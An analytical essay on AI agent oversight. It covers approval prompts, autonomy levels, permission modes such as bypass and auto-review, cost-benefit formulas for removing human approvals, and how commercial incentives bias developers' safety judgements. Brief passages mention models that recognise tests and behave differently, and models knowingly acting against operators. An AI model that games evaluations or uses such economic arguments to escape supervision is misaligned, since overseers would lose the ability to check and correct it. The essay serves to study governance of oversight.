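# Why the commercial value of AI agents rises as human oversight of them falls

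## How AI agents are supervised and how they are sold

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies sell agents to do work, and most of these products let a person supervise that work in some way. Supervision costs money because when an agent stops to ask permission, someone has to read and answer the request, and the task may stall until they do. An agent that can safely proceed without asking is therefore likely to be worth more to its buyer, and much of the debate about commercial agents is about who decides whether an agent can do so safely.

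### One task from start to finish

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The agent's model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, for instance to open a file or submit a form.

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and sells agents that run on them, gives an example in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) of an employee who asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the payee, picks an expense category and files the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses and asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy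 from the shared drive. This question is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one proposed action before the agent takes it. The employee agrees, and the agent updates its plan to include the policy and continues until the receipts are submitted or it hits another obstacle.

In this case the prompt came from the model. It can also come from the harness, Anthropic's term for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. A harness might require the user to confirm each expense before the agent submits it, so a trip with twenty receipts could produce twenty prompts, even if the model would not otherwise have asked about any of them. A company can remove such a rule by changing a setting, but the model's tendency to ask comes largely from training.

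### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can oversee an agent by approving its actions before it takes them, watching it work and interrupting it, or reviewing the finished work. The employee with the receipts might confirm every claim in advance, watch and step in when the agent files a client dinner under travel, or read the completed report.

Users who stop approving each of an agent's actions can still watch it work and review the results. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops). Anthropic interprets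 this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but the data is not enough to confirm it. Both figures are averages over users with a given amount of experience, so they do not show whether anyone was watching the particular sessions that ran without approvals. They also come from one company's product, which people overwhelmingly use for software engineering.

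Some products keep user approval but move it to a different stage of the work. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user edits and approves a whole plan before the work begins, and can still intervene while the agent is working. Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, can also produce a plan for review. After the work, it shows the user the changed lines of code, and sometimes a written walkthrough of the changes and how to test them.

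Other products omit more than approvals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. With two of the browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from the company Browser Use, the user had no way to be involved between sending the request and getting the result. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously had none. For twelve, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. They worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some of the missing controls may exist but be undocumented.

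An interrupt button also needs somebody there to press it. When an agent works unattended, with nobody watching or approving its steps, people can only review its actions afterwards, which is too late to prevent an irreversible one. Such actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions, from limited context.

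### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most widely used terms for how much a person still does when working with an agent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each of five levels after the user's remaining role. To show how the levels differ, it describes how an agent at each one would handle the same request for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

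At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand. Microsoft Copilot is their example. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any moment, as with OpenAI's web-browsing agent, confusingly called Operator. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it does most of the planning and work. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example.

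At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues place Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, at this level. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and shut the agent off in an emergency, but otherwise just receives the finished report. Feng and colleagues' examples of level 5 were research systems. Staufer and colleagues later gave the same rating to the Breeze agents, a commercial product from the business software company HubSpot, once a customer has set them to start automatically when data changes.

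Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. If they are right, a better model does not by itself produce an agent that acts alone, because someone has to choose to let it. The behaviour of Claude Code's users fits this idea reasonably well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model.

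The levels are a rough guide at best. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4, and Breeze sits at levels 1 to 3 while the customer is designing an agent and at level 5 afterwards. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible "user", so a low level does not guarantee that a human is involved. They also concede that the risk may barely differ between adjacent levels, since a level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval for a dangerous act is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

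### Permission settings in coding agents

Coding agents offer this choice as a list of settings. The settings below come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for its coding agent Codex, and Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. The Antigravity lists come from Google's tutorial.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|
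| Approve every action | Manual mode: only reading files needs no prompt | Read-only with approval on request: prompts before edits, commands and network access | "Require review": prompts before every terminal command |
| Allow listed commands | Rules that pre-approve named tools or commands | "Untrusted" policy: prompts for anything outside a trusted set | Lists of allowed file paths and web addresses |
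| Automated check | Auto mode: a second model reviews actions | Auto-review: a reviewer agent answers eligible requests | No equivalent among these settings |
| No check | Bypass permissions | Full access, with approvals off | "Always proceed": terminal commands run without a prompt |

A sandbox is a technical limit on what an agent's actions can reach, regardless of who approved them. With Codex's usual preset, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, and the operating system keeps it there. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the customer is then trusting enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions. So an agent that never asks for approval may be highly trusted, or it may be running in a sealed container where it can do little harm. Anthropic recommends its own no-check mode only for isolated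 containers and virtual machines.

How closely an agent is supervised depends largely on its default settings, which apply unless the customer changes them. When Anthropic wrote *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default was an approval prompt for every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). By November 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions. Codex sends its approval requests to the user unless somebody chooses the reviewer agent. Google lists "Always proceed" as the default for terminal commands in its enterprise settings, although the same defaults block the agent from files outside its working folders and turn off its browser.

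Users also loosen the settings themselves. Google's *Manage agent permissions* describes a prompt for its Android development agent that offers "Always allow" alongside a one-time "Allow", so users can remove approval steps one click at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands by June 2026, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Many of the rules let the agent run any code in a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers that practically equivalent to allowing any command, so a seemingly narrow list of approved commands can leave the agent effectively unchecked.

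### Who controls the settings

Up to three companies are involved in supplying and using an agent. The developer trains the underlying model, the vendor sells the agent product, and the deployer uses the agent in its own operations. For HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI is the developer, HubSpot is the vendor, and any business that uses Breeze on its customer records is a deployer.

A developer influences approvals mainly through training. Anthropic, for example, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. The vendor decides which permission settings exist and which one is the default. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default. The deployer then chooses among those settings, and a customer using HubSpot's Breeze can have agents run in the background with no approvals. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither side has complete information, since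 HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and its customers cannot inspect the model. The developer may know even less, because an agent that looks autonomous in Anthropic's API traffic may have a downstream human reviewer whom Anthropic cannot see.

Deployers of coding agents have fairly strong controls. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes rules that let an administrator forbid the setting under which Codex never asks for approval, require automatic review, or force a prompt before particular commands. Employees cannot override these rules. However, if Codex cannot fetch the rules that an administrator keeps on OpenAI's servers, and has no valid stored copy, it runs without them. Anthropic lets administrators disable auto mode, and can also turn it off from its own servers. Employees choose among the settings that remain available.

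### How vendors charge

Seat pricing is a fixed charge for each human user. A firm with forty users pays for forty seats, whether each user gives the agent one task a month or one an hour.

Under usage pricing, customers pay for the computation they use, usually counted in tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. Google warns its customers that a single prompt can consume an unbounded number of tokens, because an agent keeps planning, running code and checking the results.

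Under outcome pricing, the buyer pays for each task the agent completes, such as resolving a customer query. The contract has to define what counts as completion and set what the buyer owes when the agent escalates a task to a person.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train a model, sell a coding agent that runs on it, and choose the permission setting in which the agent starts. When one of these companies decides that its agent can act without a person's approval, it is judging a product it earns money from. An open question is whether the company also earns more when it judges the agent safe to act alone.

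## The case that removing approvals makes an agent more valuable

An approval prompt takes up a person's time, can leave the agent idle, and limits how many agents that person can supervise. Removing the prompts removes these problems, but also whatever protection the person provided. The argument for removing them is that, for most ordinary tasks, the protection is worth less than the time it takes.

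### What one task is worth

A simple formula for the net value of a task to the deployer is:

V − c − n·t·w − (1 − d)·q·L

V is the value of the finished result and c is the cost of running the agent. The agent shows n approval prompts, and each takes a person t hours to handle. That person's time costs w an hour, so the approvals cost n·t·w. q is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action during the task, L is the loss if the action goes through, and d is the share of harmful actions that somebody catches in time.

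If a person's approval is the only check, removing it saves n·t·w but adds d·q·L to the expected loss, because d drops to zero. So approvals pay for themselves only when d·q·L exceeds n·t·w.

In an illustrative example, a task produces 20 prompts, each takes one minute to review, and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so the approvals cost $20. One task in a thousand involves a harmful action (q = 0.1%), and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, the catch rate of paid testers in an Anthropic experiment. The other numbers are invented.

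| Loss from a harmful action | Expected loss with no check | Loss the reviewer averts | Cost of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5 | $0.68 | $20 |
| $147,000 | $147 | $20 | $20 |
| $500,000 | $500 | $68 | $20 |

The deployer's $20 of review prevents 68 cents of expected loss when $5,000 is at stake, and $68 when $500,000 is at stake. Approvals break even at a potential loss of n·t·w / (d·q), which is $20 / (0.136 × 0.001), or about $147,000. Few coding or office tasks put that much at risk in a single action, so on these numbers most approvals cost more than they save.

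The break-even loss is quite sensitive to the inputs. It would fall to $20,000 if the reviewer caught every harmful action, and to about $14,700 even with the weak reviewer if one task in a hundred involved a harmful action. The input q is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible can't be used for q, because an irreversible action such as sending an email is usually what the user wanted.

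*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar model, which compares the cost of reviewing one action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. In the simplest version, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost, and none otherwise. That version assumes a reviewer who never misses. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected harm has to be more than seven times the cost of a review before reviewing is worthwhile. The fuller version allows for errors that spread because an agent builds on its own unreviewed mistakes, and the best policy is then often to review only some of the actions. If the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, for example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of them. The model is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data, but it suggests that the best number of approvals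 can be low without being zero.

Better models probably strengthen the case for removing approvals. They can take on longer tasks, which have more steps and so more approval prompts. The computation for a given task also tends to get cheaper, while an hour of a skilled person's time does not. If better models also make fewer harmful mistakes, each prompt prevents fewer of them on average. But people tend to give better agents access to more important systems, which raises L.

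### Waiting for an answer

The formula counts the minute a person spends on each prompt, but not the time before they notice it. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how coding agents use computing resources, found that the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes and a tenth of waits lasted more than 20 minutes. If people answered approval prompts at about that speed, a task with 20 prompts would include about two waits that long.

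*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 35,037 production coding sessions. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools, and most idle stretches lasted between one and ten minutes. But sessions also sit idle while people decide what to ask for next or after they leave for the night, so approvals may account for only a small part of the idle time.

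It's also not obvious that leaving an agent idle loses much value. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the most common time limit for deployed agents was in minutes, and only 5 of its 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses. Some deployers collected requests and ran them overnight. People interviewed for the study pointed out that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague.

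An approval prompt delays an agent most when nobody is there to answer it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If it had stopped at 10:15 to ask for an approval that takes a minute to give, it would probably have done almost nothing until Zhou came back.

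### How many agents one person can run

Suppose an agent runs for r minutes and then needs h minutes of a person's attention. It takes up h/(r+h) of that person's time, so the person can keep at most (r+h)/h agents running. If each agent runs for 5 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up a sixth of the person's time, and the person can keep 6 running. If each runs for 45 minutes and then needs 1, the person can keep 46 running.

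This formula comes from robotics. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich called the limit "fan-out" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* and used it to estimate how many robots one operator could handle. They warned that a longer r isn't always an improvement, since a designer can get one by slowing the robot down. They also noted that a robot may run longer only because its operator spent longer writing the instructions, which also raises h.

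Real operators fall short of the limit. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, note that the formula assumes requests arrive one at a time and the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help. In practice, requests pile up and operators fail to notice some of them. Nehme and Cummings describe a correction that adds the time lost in these ways to h, giving a limit of 1 + r/(h + lost time). If each request loses two minutes, the limit of 46 agents falls to 16, and the limit of 6 falls below 3.

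An agent's value also depends on how well its user judges what it can do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work unaided from the time its operator believes it can. It finds that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots people manage, and that the error grows as the operator's estimate diverges from the robot's real ability. An agent that could safely run for 45 minutes saves little time if its user checks on it every five minutes.

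People also run fairly few coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several. Most worked with two to four sessions, and the most they had ever run ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Zhou, who uses auto mode for all of his coding, usually has three or four sessions open.

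A likely reason is that approvals are only part of h. The person also has to plan the work, remember what each agent is doing and read the results. If a 45-minute run produces 15 minutes of reading, one person can supervise at most 4 agents, however few approvals they request. Long and colleagues built a tool to help with planning and tracking, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the tool, the developers finished tickets at a 63% higher rate and, on average, supervised one more agent at their peak. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

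### What Anthropic reports about auto mode

The most direct evidence on how approvals affect an agent's output comes from Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging). According to Vorwerck, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures for their coding agents.

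If auto mode caused the whole 25% increase in pull requests, and the extra ones were as useful as the rest, four engineers would do the work of five. That would be worth far more than the seconds people save by not clicking "approve". But users chose whether to turn auto mode on, and Anthropic describes no adjustment for differences between those who did and those who didn't. Productive engineers with a lot of routine work may be the most eager to get rid of approval prompts.

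There is good evidence that this kind of self-selection can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. Early adopters were nearly two standard deviations ahead of other developers before they started using the AI tools. The study therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. It estimated that AI had raised output per developer by a factor of about 1.5. Raw output per developer had risen by a factor of 2.09, but the researchers could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. Because the study covers the adoption of AI tools in general, it doesn't show whether the 25% figure for auto mode is too high, but it shows why a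 simple comparison of users and non-users is weak evidence.

The ninefold figure is harder to interpret as a productivity gain. Removing the prompts for file edits and shell commands would lengthen the gaps between interruptions even if the agent got no more done. The figure does suggest that n, the number of prompts per task, has fallen a lot. If a task that used to produce 20 prompts now produces two or three, the approvals in the example cost $2 or $3 instead of $20.

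Pull requests also measure output, whereas a deployer cares about value. He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, which is some evidence that developers weren't just splitting up their work to hit the target. They say this does not show what the added code was worth. The added code also cost more to produce, so c rose along with output. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

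### What it costs to check an agent's work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats checking as the main constraint on the value AI can add. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on the wage of someone qualified to judge, how experienced they are, and how long a mistake takes to show. That delay can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad venture capital investment. Experience makes checking faster, but if experts' wages rise faster than their speed, checking still becomes more expensive.

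In Catalini and colleagues' model, an agent's work is productive only if automating it costs less than a human's wage and verifying it is affordable for that task. They call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". They argue that this zone is growing and that firms will deploy agents in it without checks, because the firm keeps the gain while other people bear part of the harm. L in the formula above includes only the deployer's losses, so removing approvals can raise an agent's commercial value while leaving society as a whole worse off. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many tasks are in this zone today.

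A similar conflict can arise inside a firm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The employee weighs the effort of checking against the harm a failure would do to them personally, which is often less than the harm to the employer. The employee can then rationally delegate and barely check, even when the employer would be better off with the task done by hand. A small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can tip them from checking carefully to not checking at all. This suggests that some deployers are paying for scrutiny they don't get. They could respond by dropping the approvals, or by giving the reviewer more reason to care about the outcome.

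Software teams offer the best evidence so far on what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it. At one company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up partly through more human review, but mostly by shifting the work to automated tools.

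Other data supports this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing better and faster, yet those who used it for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. That might be because the people with the longest queues tried it first. According to figures from the software analytics vendor Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91%.

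However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than those from humans, possibly because they were narrower in scope. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged instantly, while others led to long exchanges with maintainers that the agent eventually abandoned. Review effort therefore varies widely around the average, with many changes needing almost no attention and some needing a great deal.

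These studies cover the review of finished code rather than the approval of an agent's individual actions, but both take the same people's time. A company that removes approval prompts so that its agents produce more will need more review at the end, unless it is willing to accept some of the work unread.

### When removing approvals does not pay

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), argues that AI speeds up work where errors are minor and results are easy to test. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, he expects the bottleneck to move from doing the work to certifying it. In the formula, a large enough L outweighs any time saved.

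Even enthusiastic users of auto mode seem to accept this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which is roughly comparing n·t·w with d·q·L. At Nuro, Zhou reviews each comment before Claude posts feedback on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their caution is more informative than their praise. Anthropic also still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

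Some costly errors are easy to miss. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent wrote code together and 0.12 when humans wrote it alone. People may rely on agents for different kinds of projects, so the lack of human involvement did not necessarily cause the gap. But a vulnerability can go unnoticed for months, so a deployer who counts only visible failures will underestimate q.

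Approvals are also worth keeping when they are cheap. If one well-placed prompt caught as many harmful actions as the 20 in the example, the approvals would cost $1 and the break-even loss would fall from $147,000 to about $7,400. One way to use fewer prompts is to have people approve a plan before the work starts, which can also improve the result, a benefit the formula leaves out. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so people evidently use that step to change the agent's course. Another way is to require approval only for risky cases. The model in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* uses simple features such as file types and the size of the change. By flagging a fifth of the pull requests, it identified 69% of those that would take the most effort to review.

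The saving can also disappear if the checking just happens later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when people stop supervising each step, verification moves to before and after the run. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation, and someone has to check the result afterwards and repair any damage. Suppose a deployer removes the 20 one-minute prompts and the reviewer then needs 25 extra minutes to work out what the agent did. The deployer loses $5, before counting any harm that an approval would have prevented.

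Late checking may be less effective too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked an agent's work using a log of its steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. But a reviewer at the end can judge the work as a whole without holding up the agent, and may have little left to read if the task has a reliable automatic test. Zhou's overnight agents at Nuro work on tasks like this, where a measured score shows whether each change has helped. Even so, in the morning they hand over pull requests for an engineer to review.

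## The case that developers profit from judging their own agents trustworthy

When an agent stops asking for approval, the deployer saves time and the developer may earn more. The developer also has a large say in whether the agent is safe enough to stop asking. The argument that this skews developers' judgement has four premises:

1. An agent is worth more to its buyer when it needs fewer approvals.
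2. The developer captures part of that extra value.
3. The developer sets the default and produces most of the evidence about the agent's safety.
4. That evidence leaves room for judgement.

If all four hold, a developer deciding whether its agent can act alone will tend towards "yes". But an agent may well be trustworthy even though its developer had a financial reason to think so.

The gain to buyers is fairly clear for routine work, but much less clear where one mistake could be very expensive. The developer's share of that gain depends on pricing. A company that charges for tokens earns more when its agents do more unattended work, while one that charges per seat may earn nothing extra until the customer renews.

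### Who produces the evidence

At the end of 2025, developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued. The researchers found documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The public therefore had no safety results for most of the agents, and for the rest it relied mainly on the companies selling them.

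Developers have good reasons to assess their own agents. They can see how they trained the model and what it did in internal use, and some of those details have to stay confidential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". That is sensible engineering advice, but it gives the decision to a company that makes more money if it relaxes the requirements.

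Outsiders can't easily check developers' judgements of their own agents. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so people who look for flaws risk a ban or legal action. Some developers give outside assessors access to confidential information, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a developer can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. They think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more outside assessment.

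Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, object in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the companies building the models are also "deciding what counts as passing". They point out that if Boeing found a structural problem in a new plane, it wouldn't decide alone whether the plane could fly. They support a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks.

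These critics are mostly writing about severe risks from the most advanced models, and the argument about approval prompts applies their reasoning to a more ordinary decision. Outsiders probably scrutinize that decision less, since a new model gets a lot of attention from the press and researchers, while a change to a default permission setting may get only a blog post.

Developers may be losing some of their control over the evidence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, though questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht,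 2026). If that body could block a release, the developer's own verdict would matter much less. Freedman and Hadfield would still prefer verifiers outside the industry to a body run by the industry.

### Why testing doesn't settle the question

An agent that takes a harmful action in one out of every hundred tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test tasks without taking any. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether 300 clean runs show that an agent is ready to work alone, particularly if customers will give it millions of tasks.

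The tests may also differ from real work in ways that affect the results. Anthropic concedes on its Alignment Science Blog that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, and that it can't confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it.

When an agent misbehaves in a test, somebody has to interpret what happened. Anthropic tries to distinguish a model that made an ordinary mistake from one that knowingly went against the operator. Its researchers look at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning, though they treat that reasoning with caution. The two diagnoses call for different safeguards, and one problem may cost much less to fix than the other. A team under pressure to release could easily find the diagnosis with the less expensive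 fix more convincing.

### How much risk it pays to accept

A simple model shows how a developer's incentives can differ from everyone else's, even if it estimates the risk perfectly. Suppose that releasing an agent with fewer approvals would earn the developer an extra ΔR. There is a chance p that the release leads to a serious failure, which would cause a total loss of L. The developer bears a share s of that loss, through refunds, lawsuits and departing customers, and other people bear the rest. The developer's expected gain is

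ΔR − p·s·L

so the release is profitable whenever p is below ΔR/(s·L).

For example, if ΔR is $10 million and L is $1 billion, a developer that bears the whole loss would accept up to a 1% chance of failure. One that bears a tenth of the loss would accept up to 10%. At a 10% chance of failure, the total expected loss is $100 million, ten times what the developer stands to gain. If the developer's share of the loss, s, were only 1%, it would break even on the release even if failure were certain.

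The comparison leaves out customers' gains, and including them weakens the argument somewhat. Suppose the release creates $50 million of value in total, of which the developer captures $10 million. For society as a whole, the release is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 5%. The developer's limit is still 10%, which is twice as high. But if the developer captured only $2.5 million, its limit would be 2.5%, and it would keep some approvals that are worth removing. A developer following its own interest takes too much risk when its share of the gain exceeds its share of the loss, and too little when its share of the gain is smaller.

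None of these quantities is easy to measure, and s may be the hardest. It includes damage to the developer's reputation, which could be large enough to remove the problem. But s would be smaller for a failure that harms outsiders and that nobody traces to the agent.

### Why nobody has to be dishonest

The model assumes that the developer knows p. In practice, the developer's staff have to estimate p, and a range of estimates may be defensible. If the limit is 10% and the evidence is consistent with anything from 5% to 20%, whether the release is profitable depends on which reasonable estimate they use. The developer's interest can then affect the estimate as well as the limit, even if nobody lies.

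Developers can favor their own agents through their choice of tests. They decide which tasks to include, how realistic to make them and how many failures to tolerate. These questions rarely have one right answer, and a series of small choices that each seem reasonable can add up to an easy test.

Commercial pressure can also bias a developer's judgment through the decision about when to stop testing. Imagine an agent that isn't safe enough but has a 20% chance of passing a round of tests by luck. After each failure, the team makes a change it believes will help, then tests again. If the changes in fact do nothing and the rounds are independent, the agent has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. The team may sincerely believe that it found a problem and fixed it. To avoid this mistake, it would have to keep testing after a pass as persistently as after a failure, which is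 hard to justify to colleagues who are waiting to ship.

Motivated reasoning, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, also pushes developers toward judging their agents trustworthy, as does the feedback they get. Users complain straight away about too many approval prompts, but the harm from removing too many may be rare and slow to appear, and it may be unclear whether an approval would have prevented it.

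Selection alone can produce optimism. If five developers make equally careful estimates of the same risk, their estimates will differ by chance, and the developer with the lowest estimate is likely to be the first to remove human approval steps.

Some leaders of these companies accept that they face this problem. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech at the Vatican that sincere people at every leading AI company, including his own, "will always be influenced by those incentives", by which he meant commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He asked for critics outside those incentives. Wagman (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". These admissions deserve some weight, although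 they require little of the company and may help it look candid.

A more specific example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause if it found that a model had reached certain levels of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy was that it gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those levels. They came to view the new policy fairly positively, but they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. For now, they write, it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The example shows that Anthropic recognised the incentive, not that any of its assessments were wrong.

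### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence that financial incentives like this change verdicts comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the required measurements at a typical plant. That suggests some auditors weren't taking them all.

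*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The other plants kept the old arrangement.

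Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an important air pollutant, but 59% were above it according to independent measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed group, so more honest auditors can't fully explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, at least, better incentives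 removed much of the bias.

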